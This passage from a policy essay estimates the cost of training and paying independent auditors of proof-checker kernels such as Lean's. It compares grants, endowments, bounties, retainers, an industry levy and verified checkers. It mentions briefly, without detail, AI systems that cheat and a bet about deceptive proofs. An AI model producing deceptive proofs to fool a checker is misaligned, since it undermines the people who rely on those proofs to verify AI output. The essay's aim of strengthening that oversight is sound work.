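All the inputs to this illustrative budget are assumptions. There are 30 auditors, three of whom leave each year. Training takes five years, so replacing them requires 15 trainees at any time. A trainee costs $150,000 a year. An auditor costs $250,000 a year and spends a fifth of their time on audits, teaching and practice.

- Trainees: 15 × $150,000 = $2.25 million
- Auditors: 30 × 1/5 × $250,000 = $1.5 million
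- Total: $3.75 million a year

The figure for auditors may be too low. Gerko's grant to the Lean FRO funds five engineers for three years, or about $333,000 per engineer per year if all of it goes to them.

A fifth of a working year is about 45 days. The two practice tests would take ten of them. If each trainee needs half a day of an auditor's time every week, teaching would take another 11 days per auditor on average. That leaves each auditor 24 days a year to examine checkers that people use. The whole group would have about 700 days, roughly as much as three full-time auditors. That might be enough to follow the changes to several kernels, but not to examine each of them from scratch every year.

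| If one assumption changes | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| No change | $3.75 million |
| Training takes two years, so six trainees are enough | $2.4 million |
| Half the trainees leave as soon as they finish | $6 million |
| An auditor costs $500,000 a year | $5.25 million |
| Verified checkers halve the number of auditors needed | $1.9 million |

Nobody knows how long training would take, though a good programmer who already knows type theory might need only one to three years. A funder could start with five trainees, for $750,000 a year, and test how well they find faults planted in proof checkers before paying to train more.

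The proposed budget is small compared with what donors already spend on mathematics. XTX Markets (2026) has committed $40 million to scholarships for 150 gifted students, slightly more than the budget for ten years. But training one auditor for five years at $150,000 a year would cost $750,000, nearly three times as much as one of those scholarships. RAND justified similar spending on submarine designers by showing that rebuilding the group would cost more. No comparable estimate exists for auditors.

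### Ways to pay

Funding for auditors could come through grants, permanent posts, bounties for finding faults, retainers for people with other jobs, or a levy on AI companies. The sums for posts, retainers and the levy are calculated from the budget, and the judgements are inferences.

| Form | Cost | Continuity | Independence from companies whose proofs need checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | About $100,000 to $1 million | One or two years | Good if a foundation picks the recipients |
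| Standing post | $250,000 a year, or $6.25 million to endow | Very good | Very good with an endowment |
| Bounty | Nothing unless someone finds a fault | None | Good, since anyone can confirm a proof of False |
| Retainer | $50,000 a year for a fifth of a person's time | Until the client stops renewing it | Depends on the client |
| Levy | $750,000 a year from each of five companies | Good while the agreement or law lasts | Good only if the companies don't pick the auditors |

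Grants are the easiest to start with. SAtRes' *Amazon Research Award for Resource-Efficient SAT in HPC & Clouds* (2026) describes a small one, which gave Dominik Schreiber $80,000 in cash and $40,000 in computing credits for work on automated solvers. But even the AI for Math Fund's two years may be too short to train an auditor, and research grants tend to reward new results. An auditor who has spent a year confirming that a kernel still seems sound has few new results to report in the next application. The Sloan Foundation supported the Lean FRO because it had learned that academic incentives suit this kind of work badly. However, the Lean FRO is set up to disband after a few years, so the problem of long-term support remains.

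An endowment could fund a permanent post for an auditor. Etingof and Gerovitch note that universities generally can't divert endowments that donors gave for mathematics, so the jobs they pay for are fairly secure. If a university spends 4% of an endowment each year, a post costing $250,000 a year requires $6.25 million. At the same rate, the $20 million that Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon for a Lean centre would support three such posts.

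Secure jobs would also make it easier to recruit trainees. Koberda mentions that the mathematician Tsimerman stopped taking graduate students because the career they were preparing for might no longer exist in recognisable form. Supervisors would have less reason to worry if their students could expect jobs as auditors. But an endowment permanently commits money to a skill that better checkers may make less necessary. Ten-year posts might be a good compromise.

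Bounties for proofs of False would help find bugs, and claims would be easy to settle, but they would do little to support human auditors. OpenAI's pipeline found and patched holes in Linux for under $1,300 each, while a person who takes two months to find a kernel bug costs about $42,000. Any bounty large enough for a person to live on would go mostly to whoever runs the most AI. Bounties also pay nothing for a careful search that finds no faults.

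Most of the existing experts already have jobs, so a retainer would suit them. They would receive an annual fee for following changes to a kernel, taking the practice tests and being available in an emergency. If the Lean FRO paid the fee, the check wouldn't be fully independent, because the experts would be judging their funder's code. Users would still benefit, as they do when software companies hire outside security firms to examine their code. An AI company that needs people to believe its proofs would have a worse conflict of interest.

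AI companies benefit most from trusted checkers, so it seems fair to ask them to fund auditors. Some already give a little. Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* explains that the company's AI system relies on Lean to verify its answers. A legal levy seems unlikely for a sum this small, but companies could agree to pay into a common fund.

The Simons Foundation's new effort is a partial precedent, because OpenAI and Anthropic contribute while the foundation runs the awards. A fund for auditors should keep that separation. It should be more careful about the AI tools and computing the companies also provide, since auditors who depended on one company's models might miss the same faults as those models. If companies paid several years in advance, they would find it harder to withdraw their money after an embarrassing report. The fund could pay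 for retainers and a few standing posts, which would give auditors more security than grants and more independence than working for one client.

### Why not buy more verified checkers?

A donor could instead spend the $3.75 million on verified checkers, which would pay for 11 engineers a year at $333,000 each. A verified checker doesn't need to be replaced the way a retiring auditor does, and once its theorem is right, it protects every proof checked with it. The Lean FRO is working on software of this sort. Its roadmap includes a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that will recheck a project with every kernel that comes with Lean.

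According to the same roadmap, users keep asking the Lean FRO for a debugger, a tool that helps programmers trace faults. The Lean FRO has decided not to invest in one now because AI agents are already so good at isolating bugs and proposing fixes. Since Lean's own developers hold this view, a donor may wonder why people should learn to diagnose bugs by hand.

Programmers can usually see an ordinary bug and test whether a fix has worked, but nobody can test a clean audit report in the same way. One expert and an AI built con-leche, a verified checker, in a matter of weeks, so a shortage of money doesn't seem to be holding back verified checkers. Eleven more engineers might soon run out of useful checkers to build. Someone with no stake in the result would still have to read the definitions behind each checker's theorem, and reread them whenever the logic changed.

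However, the objection is right about the size of the budget. If most users run verified checkers, fewer people need to know every detail of an ordinary kernel, and $1.9 million a year might be enough. A proof assistant without a verified checker in regular use should probably get one before a team is trained to audit it.

The two kinds of spending can also support each other. A trainee could write the specification of a new verified checker without AI, have an AI write the program and the proof, and then defend the specification before an examiner. The trainee would learn to judge such specifications, and users would get another checker. Max and Thomas, who made the bet about deceptive proofs, likewise urge donors to pay both the people who maintain Lean's kernel and those working on verified kernels.

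### Will auditors leave for AI companies?

AI companies like to hire people who understand logic, software security and the ways AI systems cheat. If half of the trainees left as soon as they finished, the budget would rise to $6 million a year, and the auditors who stayed might also need higher pay.

Auditors who left for AI companies could still report faults, as Selsam does at OpenAI, and could come back in an emergency. But they couldn't give an independent verdict on a kernel that their employer's results depend on. A fund could let them go on teaching and reporting faults, but bar them from signing clean audit reports until they had been out of the company for a year or two.

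Becker's argument about training applies to any single employer, but a common fund spreads the cost over all the companies that might hire the trainees. If auditors leave for AI companies, that is another reason to ask those companies to pay.

Trainees could also agree to repay part of the cost of their training if they leave early, although this might put off the people with the most job options. Retainers seem a gentler way to keep them, because a person could take a well-paid software job elsewhere and still audit checkers for 45 days a year. Interesting work may matter as much as pay, since Breitner began con-leche while on leave.

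A funder should check where the first few trainees are three years after they finish. If only one in five is still available for independent audits, each auditor gained will have cost $3.75 million in training alone, and paying existing auditors much more would be cheaper.
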